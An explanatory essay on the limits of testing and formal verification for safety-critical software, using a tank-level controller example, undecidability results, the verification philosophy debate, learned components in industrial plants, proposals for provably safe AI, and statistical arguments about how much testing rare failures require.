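# Why software in safety-critical systems cannot be fully proven correct, and what AI components change

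## Background: bugs, specifications, tests and proofs

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, lists others in twelve domains, from water treatment to satellites. Most safety-critical systems now depend on software.

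Engineers check safety-critical software mainly by testing, which means running it on chosen inputs and looking at the results, and by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that it meets a written requirement. These methods, along with many other engineering practices, have helped make aviation safe. The National Academies put the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew once a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But neither testing nor formal verification shows that a whole working system is free of faults. The reasons are easiest to see in a system small enough to print in full.

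### A tank, a valve and four lines of program

Imagine a tank 2,500 millimetres tall that fills through a valve. A sensor measures the level. Ten times a second a small computer reads the sensor, and it must close the valve when the level passes 2,000 millimetres. Its program is short:

```
level := read_sensor()      (whole millimetres, 0 to 4095)
if level >= 2000
    then command valve CLOSE
    else command valve OPEN
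```

The English requirement is ambiguous, because a level of exactly 2,000 may or may not count as having passed the limit. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, so it has to settle such cases. Here it could require that, for every whole number *level* from 0 to 4,095, the program commands CLOSE if *level* ≥ 2,000 and OPEN if *level* < 2,000.

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the result with the specification. Three sensible tests use the readings 500, 1,999 and 2,000, for which the right commands are OPEN, OPEN and CLOSE. The program passes all three. These tests establish only that it gave the right command for three readings out of 4,096, and any broader claim about the program is an inference.

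The inference can fail. Suppose another programmer writes the same rule but stores the reading in a number format that runs from −2,048 to 2,047. A reading of 2,048 turns into −2,048, which is less than 2,000, so the program opens the valve on a tank that is nearly full. This version passes all three tests. It would probably also run for months without failing, because the valve shuts at 2,000 and the level rises another 48 millimetres only if the valve leaks or water enters another way.

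The wrong number format is a bug, which is a fault in a program, its data or its configuration that can make the system do something it should not. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard source for the vocabulary, calls a fault dormant until it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system. It uses "failure" only for when the service the system delivers goes wrong. A program may therefore contain many dormant faults even when a tester sees no failures.

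Programmers still repeat the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that testing can be used to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Taken literally, the remark is too strong. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with a finite set of inputs can be tested on every one of them. A computer could run all 4,096 tank readings in well under a second.

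Even simple systems can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Dijkstra's own example was a circuit in a university computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The tank controller would have the same problem if it averaged the last ten readings to smooth out ripples. Its behaviour would then depend on ten numbers instead of one, with more than 10<sup>36</sup> possible combinations.

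The problem is worse for large programs. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For a thousand components at 99.9 percent each, that probability is about 37 percent. He concluded that sampling a program's outputs without examining its internal structure cannot establish correctness, and that the evidence must come from that structure or, as he wrote in *Structured programming*, from the program text alone.

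### What a proof adds

The argument from the tank program's text takes a few lines. Let *level* be any reading from 0 to 4,095. If it is at least 2,000, the condition in the second line is true and the program commands CLOSE, as the specification requires. If it is less than 2,000, the condition is false and the program commands OPEN, as the specification requires. These two cases cover all 4,096 readings, and the argument would be no longer for four billion. Anyone who tries it on the version with the wrong number format gets stuck at 2,048, where the stored value no longer equals the reading, and so finds the bug that the tests missed.

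Most programs contain loops, which may run any number of times, so checking a fixed list of cases is not enough. Dijkstra demonstrated the usual remedy on a program that finds the remainder of *a* divided by *d* using only doubling, halving and subtraction. The program sets *r* to *a* and *dd* to *d*, then doubles *dd* until it exceeds *r*. It then repeatedly halves *dd*, subtracting it from *r* whenever *dd* is no larger than *r*, until *dd* is back at *d*. For 17 and 5, *dd* reaches 20, then *r* drops from 17 to 7 and from 7 to 2.

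The proof uses an invariant, a relation that every pass through the halving loop preserves. Here the invariant is that *r* is at least 0 and smaller than *dd*. It is true when the loop starts, so it is still true at the end, when *dd* equals *d*. Since *r* also differs from *a* by a multiple of *d* throughout, the final *r* must be the remainder. This holds for every *a* from 0 upwards and every positive *d*, which is an infinite number of cases, so testing could never cover them all.

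For larger programs, people use proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Humans or, more recently, AI systems write the proofs, and a small core of the assistant, the proof checker, accepts or rejects each one. Full automation is impossible in general, because most interesting questions about programs with unbounded memory are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program.

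### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem about the tank program is true, and the tank can still overflow. It can do so in at least five ways:

- The sensor sticks at 1,400. The program keeps the valve open, which is correct for the reading it receives.
- A technician fits a replacement sensor that reports centimetres. A full tank now reads 250.
- The valve jams. The program commands CLOSE and nothing moves.
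- The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, contains a fault. The proof was about the text that people wrote, and the processor runs something else.
- Someone set the limit wrongly. If an open pipe leaves the tank at 1,900 millimetres, liquid spills out before the level ever reaches 2,000.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct: the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime library (ready-made code that the program calls), the hardware, and the assumptions about the surroundings, including those about the sensor, its unit of measurement and the valve. If any part of the trusted base is faulty, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the system behaves as specified.

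When Dijkstra and his colleagues built their version of the programming language ALGOL 60, they decided that two numbers should count as equal even if they differed in the last digit. Programmers could then no longer conclude from *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* that *a* = *c*, so any proof that used that step was no longer valid. The team soon reversed the decision. Dijkstra advised stating which properties of the machine a proof relies on, so that somebody can check whether the machine has them.

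Even a verified program can fail because of a compiler bug. Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both proof and testing, describes bugs in tools that verify a program and then compile it. If such a tool silently generates wrong code, the guarantee proven for the source does not extend to the compiled program, and neither the verifier nor a person reviewing the source will detect the error.

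The wrong limit is a different kind of problem because the error is in the specification. The program uses the specified limit of 2,000, but that limit is wrong.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People can easily read more into a theorem about a program than it proves. It helps to distinguish three claims: that the program meets its specification, that the specification describes what people need, and that the installed system will be safe.

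Only the claim that a program meets its specification is purely mathematical. It relates two texts, and a proof can settle it.

A specification can fail to describe what people need. The tank specification has a defect besides the possibly wrong limit. When ripples carry the surface back and forth across 2,000 millimetres, it requires the valve to close and reopen up to five times a second, which will wear the valve out. And if the tank supplies cooling water to a furnace, closing the valve may be more dangerous than leaving it open. Donaldson stresses that a proof checker cannot catch this sort of mistake; people have to review the specification and test it. Under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a service fails either because it breaks the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

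The claim that the installed system will be safe depends on the sensor, the valve, the power supply, the maintenance crew and the operator who may switch the controller off. Safety is also a matter of degree. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and count a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. Perfect safety does not exist under this definition. A system can also be safe even if its program is incorrect. The faulty tank controller, for example, would do little harm if an overflow pipe led to a basin large enough to hold the spill. Engineers in many industries present the full argument for a system's safety, with its evidence, in a document called a safety case, and a proof about the software is one item in it.

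### A camera in place of the sensor

Suppose the plant's owner replaces the level sensor with a camera behind a window in the tank wall and a neural network that estimates the level from each picture. The network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that someone wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or even billions of numbers inside the network to reduce its total error on example pictures. The National Academies note that this error seldom reaches zero, and that even a network with no errors on its training data is not guaranteed to be correct on new pictures.

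The theorem about the controller still holds after the change. For every estimate from 0 to 4,095 that the network passes on, the program issues the command that the specification requires. But if the tank stands at 2,300 and the network estimates 1,700, the required command is OPEN. The danger now lies in how the network gets a number from the picture, which the theorem does not cover.

A wrong estimate from the network affects the controller in the same way as a stuck sensor, but engineers can better identify the sensor's possible failures beforehand. They can list the ways in which a float on a rod goes wrong (it sticks, leaks or wears) and examine each. The network may go wrong because of condensation on the window, a lamp's reflection or a liquid of another colour, and its designers have no list that they know to be complete.

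A proof would need a specification, and the obvious candidate is that for every picture of the tank at level *h*, the estimate lies within 20 millimetres of *h*. This requires a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels are pictures of the tank at level *h*, and nobody knows how to write one for real scenes. Testing every picture is also infeasible, because the number of possible 100 by 100 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has more than 24,000 digits.

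Engineers can still measure how often the network errs on sample pictures, but the National Academies warn that the resulting rates are far from what safety engineers expect. On ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, while safety standards require failure rates below 10<sup>−9</sup> for some critical subsystems. The ratio between these figures means little, because one measures mislabelled images and the other measures subsystem failures. But the gap is so wide that the National Academies consider it essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

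### Where learned components already work

Learned components have four main roles in infrastructure: perception, forecasting, anomaly detection and control. According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, predictive models typically run close to the equipment, and some modern local controllers run small pre-trained ones. Large language models are mostly used in the business network. CISA and its partners also warn of drift, in which a model loses accuracy because the plant starts to produce data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process. The four-line tank program does not drift in this way, though the assumptions around it can also become outdated.

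Self-driving cars are the best-known example of perception. Their networks turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the road and the objects on it. The car's other software then acts on that picture, much as the tank controller acts on its estimate.

Honeywell sells an assistant for control rooms that predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead in pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. The lead time is hard to judge because the article gives no count of missed or false predictions. Better evidence of use comes from Evonik, a German chemical company whose models predict how a plant will behave and recommend settings. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live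 C4 Plant Operations* reports that the models run in live production at Marl and Antwerp. In one process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6 percent after a dashboard based on the models was introduced. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything.

Anomaly detection means spotting behaviour that departs from the normal pattern. In July 2026 Emerson (2026), a maker of control systems, announced a set of AI agents for power and water plants. One agent looks for early signs of wear in critical equipment and ranks the repairs. The release was to be phased, and the vendor's announcement gives little information about how the agents perform in service.

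In a control role, a learned component acts without a person in between. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, says that several of its agents directly run the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, they trained on a simulator before Yokogawa introduced them section by section, and preliminary results show that the plant uses 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

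Engineer Live also claims that the agents can adapt to situations absent from their training. It cites no test of this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' warning that a learned model should not be trusted on inputs its training data doesn't cover. If the agents err, the plant relies on its older equipment for protection. Yokogawa connected the agents to the existing control system and left the interlocks in place. Interlocks are fixed rules that block or stop equipment when a measured value passes a limit, much like the four lines that guard the tank.

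## What theorems say no verification method can do

A person can prove the four-line tank program correct in a few minutes. Engineers would prefer to automate such proofs, but no tool can determine on its own, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. The reason goes back to work that the English mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936.

### The halting problem

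A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The four-line tank program always does, but loops make halting harder to predict. A short program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Predicting whether it halts is therefore as hard as settling the conjecture.

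The halting problem asks for one procedure that takes the text of any program and any input and, after a finite time, correctly answers whether the program halts on that input. To see that there is no such procedure, suppose that somebody has written one and called it *halts*. Anyone could then use it inside another program:

```
contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text) = YES
        then repeat forever
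        else stop
```

This program uses *halts* to predict what a program would do when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. (Giving a program its own text is ordinary practice. Many compilers can translate themselves.) Now run *contrary* on the text of *contrary*:

1. If *halts* returns YES, it has predicted that *contrary* will stop. But *contrary* then repeats forever, so the prediction is wrong.
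2. If *halts* returns NO, it has predicted that *contrary* will run forever. But *contrary* then stops, so the prediction is wrong.
3. If *halts* never returns, it has failed to answer in a finite time.

Every case contradicts the assumption that *halts* always answers correctly, so the procedure cannot exist.

The theorem shows that for every proposed tool there is at least one program on which the tool gives a wrong answer or never finishes. It does not produce a program whose behaviour nobody can establish. The program *contrary* defeats only the version of *halts* built into it, and another tool, or a person reading the code, may easily work out what it does.

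### Rice's theorem and what tools give up

Few engineers care about halting for its own sake. They want to know, for example, whether a program can ever open a valve. That question is no easier. Take any program *P* that has no access to the valve, and any input *x*, and write a new program around them:

```
run P on x
command valve OPEN
```

The new program opens the valve if *P* halts on *x*, and otherwise never reaches its second line. A tool that could always determine whether a program opens the valve would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction.

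In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a general version. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program does. If some programs have the property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. A tool can always count a program's lines or check that it contains no loops, because those are properties of the program's text rather than its behavior.

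No tool can have all four of these properties for programs in general: it works without human help, always finishes, never approves an incorrect program (verification researchers call such a tool sound) and never rejects a correct one. Every practical method gives up at least one of these properties or restricts the programs it accepts.

| Method | What it gives up | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
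| Proof assistants | Working without help | People or AI systems have to find the proof |
| Sound analysers that simplify the program | Never rejecting a correct program | False alarms |
| Tools that keep refining their simplification | Always finishing | Some runs go on until somebody stops them |
| Testing, including fuzzing (running a program on masses of generated inputs) | Never approving an incorrect program | Bugs remain after every test has passed |
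| Exhaustive checking of finite systems | Covering all programs | The system must have limited memory |

False alarms come from abstraction, which means discarding detail to make a program easier to analyse. Suppose the tank also has a drain valve. The program opens the inlet below 2,000 millimetres and the drain from 2,000 upwards, and the two must never be open together. An analyser that records the possible positions of each valve separately will find that each can be open. Because it discards how the two positions are related, it warns that both may be open at once.

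Some tools fix this automatically. They examine the supposed failure, find that no reading produces it, and add the missing fact, which here is that both valves depend on the same comparison. Donaldson notes that this method is great when it works, but that it can keep adding facts forever without reaching a proof.

### Engineers choose which programs they verify

These theorems are about all possible programs, so they don't rule out proving a particular program correct. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) recounts that Turing himself did this for a small program in the late 1940s. His earlier theorem didn't prevent it, because he needed an argument for only one program.

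Engineers can also write programs in a form that makes proof easier. If every loop has a fixed maximum number of passes, the program always halts, and a tool can confirm this from the code. Coding rules for safety-critical software often require such limits. The halting problem therefore does not rule out verifying a flight controller, but it does mean that no tool can verify every program without human help. Somebody has to write the program in a suitable form or find the argument that the tool missed.

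Many neural networks also compute each answer in a fixed number of steps, so they always halt. The obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires, which a later section covers.

### Why finite memory gives little relief

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A real computer has a finite number of states, where a state is one complete setting of its memory, so in principle a tool can check every state the program can reach. The tool starts from the initial state, follows every possible input to the next states, and continues until no new states appear. If no state it reaches violates the specification, the program is correct. This is the basic form of model checking.

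Checking every state is impractical because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states. The tank readings take 12 bits each, so a controller that stores its last 25 readings, or two and a half seconds of history, holds 300 bits. That is less than 40 bytes, but it allows 2<sup>300</sup> states, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A machine that examined 10<sup>18</sup> states per second would need more than 10<sup>54</sup> times the present age of the universe to check them all. For a cheap controller chip with 2 kilobytes of memory, the number of possible states has more than 4,900 digits.

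Researchers call this the state explosion problem. It also appears when engineers combine components, because their numbers of states multiply. Ten pumps with 100 states each have 10<sup>20</sup> combined states.

But a proof need not list every state, however many there are. Suppose the controller with 25 stored readings closes the valve when their average is at least 2,000. The proof needs only two cases, as it did for a single reading. Verification tools search for such shortcuts automatically, and Donaldson describes where the main techniques stop working.

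One technique skips states that are equivalent to states already checked. If ten identical pumps are all connected to each other, swapping any of them makes no difference, so a tool may reduce its work by a factor of up to 3.6 million, the number of ways to order ten things. If the pumps form a ring, only rotations leave the system unchanged, and the factor falls to about ten. The technique does not help if the system has no symmetry. A related technique ignores the order of events that do not affect each other, but the number of remaining states usually still grows exponentially with the number of components running at the same time.

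Symbolic methods describe many states with one formula. For example, *level* ≥ 2,000 covers 2,096 readings. Some tools store such sets as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about single bits. The size of a diagram can depend enormously on the order of the questions. To test whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram needs about 100 nodes if the questions alternate between the two numbers. If all the questions about one number come before those about the other, it needs almost 13 billion.

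Other tools, such as Dafny, translate a program and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The solver relies on rules of thumb that are sensitive to how a formula is written, so renaming a variable can make a previously successful proof fail or run out of time. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, that verified code stopped passing after small, seemingly unrelated edits. On one project, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

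These theorems are compatible with the successes of verification. They allow an automatic and exact answer for finite systems, but in practice a tool must also find that answer quickly enough. No general formula predicts from a program's size whether it will.

### Can a proof be about a machine?

Even a perfect tool would prove only properties of a mathematical description of a program. People have disputed since the 1970s whether such a proof can establish what a physical computer will do.

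In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used the practice of mathematics to argue against program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, generalise it and use it. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese groups reached contradictory results by long calculations. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's error. A third group's proof later supported the Americans.

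De Millo and colleagues argued that people cannot trust a proof that nobody reads, and that program verifications are long, tedious and nearly unreadable. They concluded that people must either accept these verifications blindly or not accept them at all.

In a later note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport credited De Millo, Lipton and Perlis with excellent observations but rejected their conclusions. He thought they had compared sensible engineering without verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended, though he admitted that there were quite a few of those. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin reread their paper forty years on and, in a mailing-list message titled *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), found its account of how mathematical proofs differ from program verifications largely accurate. He added that Lamport had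 noticed the same difference but drawn another conclusion from it.

Proof checkers have since weakened the argument about unread proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a Metamath proof checker of about 300 lines of code. People can study those 300 lines even if they could never follow a million-step proof, and others can write independent checkers. De Millo and colleagues' argument still applies to the specification, which people have to review.

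In 1985 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof can show that a program fits its model of the world, but not that the model fits the world. Every model leaves things out. His best-known example is from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the specification had left out the moon.

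People at the station's headquarters doubted the warning, which suggests that designers should let humans override a machine. But Smith saw a dilemma. Giving operators more power makes it harder to prove anything about a system, since the programs people had proved correct involved little human interaction. Operators also make mistakes, as they did in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

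The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping claim in 1988, arguing that deduction alone cannot establish what a program in a computer's memory will do, because the program is a physical cause. He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures. According to Paulson's *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Fetzer regarded program verification as impossible in principle because it confused two kinds of knowledge.

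Verification researchers replied in several ways. Ladkin's refutation takes only a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and a specification may be so weak that it is true of everything. Every program meets such a specification, including one running on real hardware, so verification is not always impossible. This argument works against the literal claim, but it does not help the owner of a tank, because the tank's specification rules something out.

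Paulson, a verification researcher, argues that engineers have to support each assumption in a proof's trusted base, though not necessarily with another proof. For example, someone who verifies the design of a secure system usually assumes that nobody can break the encryption, so confidence in the encryption has to come from elsewhere.

The two camps agreed more than their tone suggested. Fetzer and Martin (1990) discussed online whether a formal proof absolutely guarantees a program's performance or gives only relative and inconclusive evidence about it. Fetzer summarised the positions, and Martin replied that he disagreed with effectively none of the summary. Fetzer also protested that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

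Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do. A proof about software is still useful, just as structural engineers' calculations are useful even though they assume idealised beams. Evidence about the hardware has to come from tests and experience.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The same dispute has returned in AI research. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, especially when adversaries look for weaknesses. They propose that developers provide a quantitative guarantee with the help of three components:

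- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proposal allows world models and verifiers of varying strength. A world model may be a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands, a set of cause-and-effect models that experts have fully checked, or a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count only the stronger options as guarantees.

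For a self-driving car, their specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The world model would cover the rest of the car, other road users and the weather. The model's assumptions may fail on the road, so the car would also monitor them and, if they failed, switch to a simpler backup system with a more limited safety specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. If a model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* in each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The tank controller takes 864,000 steps a day. With an *ε* of one in a million, the guaranteed chance of a day without a violation is only 42 percent. With one in a billion, it is 99.9 percent for a day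 but about 73 percent for a year. These are lower bounds, and the real system may do much better. But a useful guarantee needs a very small *ε*, and the proof does not show that *ε* is that small.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. This is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, not just the one an attacker needs. Finally, they reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

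Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips to operate only after checking a proof that the intended action is safe. They base part of their case on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it holds in every mathematical structure that satisfies them. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have a way to fail, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find.

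The argument is sound for a finite machine with a complete mathematical description. But the theorem sets no useful limit on the length of the proof, so finding one could be as hopeless as listing 2<sup>300</sup> states. The theorem also applies only to structures that satisfy the axioms, so if the axioms leave out heat or wear, a real device can fail despite a valid proof.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of both proposals, makes this gap his main objection. He compares them with the verification of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the program, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

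He also doubts that anyone can build the required models soon. To prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a valid proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether a machine was the one the proof described, because it might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door.

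Omohundro answers that proofs about physical systems do not always need a simulation. One can prove from the equation for an ideal spring that its total energy never changes, which limits its motion for all future time. He also says that he and Tegmark are proposing something more modest than Dickson assumes. A DNA synthesiser would refuse any sequence without a digital signature from an approved authority, so it would not have to work out which sequences are harmful. Tamper-detecting hardware would erase the synthesiser's secret keys if somebody opened it. On the halting problem, he notes that engineers can design their systems for verification from the start. He accepts that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and wants to limit their probability and the damage they do.

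This narrower plan is much more plausible, because a conventional program with a clear specification can check a signature. But it leaves the hard judgement about biology to the authority that signs. Dickson's point about inspection also still stands, because the claim about tampering and the claim that the installed machine matches the design are both about a physical object. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list the errors in treating a physical device as a computation among the problems researchers still have to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

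Omohundro also suggests using proofs to confirm that a bridge design follows established engineering rules. Another participant in the debate objected that those rules assume a well-meaning designer, and that a hostile one might follow them all and still design a bridge that collapses. Specifications written to catch ordinary mistakes may not stop a capable adversary.

The chance that physicists will revise their theories is a weaker objection to safety proofs. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that such a revision might make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely well supported within certain limits, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those limits. For a tank or a car, the errors that matter are much more likely to come from the simplified engineering model or from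 missing data about the device.

### Theorems and failure rates

An impossibility theorem can refute some claims without any testing, such as a vendor's claim that its fully automatic tool always finishes and never errs on any program. But the theorem is no reason to reject a tool that handles most of the programs a company writes. The company can learn how often the tool succeeds only by using it on those programs.

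Similarly, nobody can calculate a failure rate for the installed system from a correctness theorem without measurements, such as how often sensors stick.

The need for measurements is greater with learned components, for which even the specification is often missing. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude that existing methods do not deliver provable guarantees for systems that contain them. Failures of neural networks are so easy to find, they add, that a perfect network for a real-world task seems unlikely. They propose to aim for statistical guarantees instead, starting from the probability that a network errs on a random input:

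*G* = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) · [*N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

Here *N*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the right answer, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in use. The bracket equals 1 if the network's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. For the camera on the tank, *p* would have to reflect how often the window fogs up, which an engineer can learn only by watching the window.

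## How much testing a rare failure requires

An engineer who has no proof that the tank controller works can still run it and count its failures. If it runs for a year without failing, it probably fails rarely, and a short calculation shows how low a failure rate the engineer can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose that failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. Divide the test into *n* short steps, each with the same small probability *p* of failure. The probability of completing every step without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. In a test of *t* hours the expected number of failures, *pn*, equals *rt*, so

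*P*(no failure in *t* hours) = *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

The test is good evidence if a system with an unacceptable failure rate would probably have failed it. "Probably" often means 95 percent by convention, so a system that fails at rate *r* should have only a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting that chance, *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, to 0.05 gives a test length of *t* = ln 20 / *r*, or about 3/*r*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the test has to run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures that the engineer wants to claim.

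A year has about 8,770 hours, so the engineer may claim with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails less than once in 2,900 hours, or four months. "95 percent confidence" means that a controller with a higher failure rate would fail at least 95 percent of such tests, not that the claim has a 95 percent probability of being true.

The rule also works for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a reactor's shutdown system, if testers count demands instead of hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can support that figure by running 30,000 simulated demands without a failure.

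### One failure in a billion hours

Other industries have much stricter requirements. The most frequently quoted, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour in civil airliners. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

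Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make testing practical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and the paper notes that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

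Reliability growth models extrapolate from the bugs engineers have already fixed by fitting a curve to the failure rate as it falls during debugging. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. A flight controller that takes ten inputs per second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> per input. Even if the fitted curve stayed accurate down to that rate, the team would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

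Debugging slows down because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing such a fault barely changes the program's failure rate.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still considered their earlier basic message valid. They noted that as tests grow longer, more of the doubt concerns the test equipment, including the program that judges whether each answer is right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10<sup>−7</sup> per demand, and a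 newer design needed 10<sup>−9</sup>. This raises the number of failure-free demands required in testing from 30 million to three billion.

### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Although many people die on American roads, deaths are rare per mile driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

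Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two more demanding claims and for less serious events.

| Claim about the cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent, if it is near the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
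| 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give a fleet that really is 20 percent better an 80 percent chance of passing the test. For a fleet only 5 percent better, the distance needed to test the death rate rises to 215 billion miles.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the 275-million-mile test. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of finishing with none is *e*<sup>−1.5</sup>, or 22 percent. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. This is why Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound.

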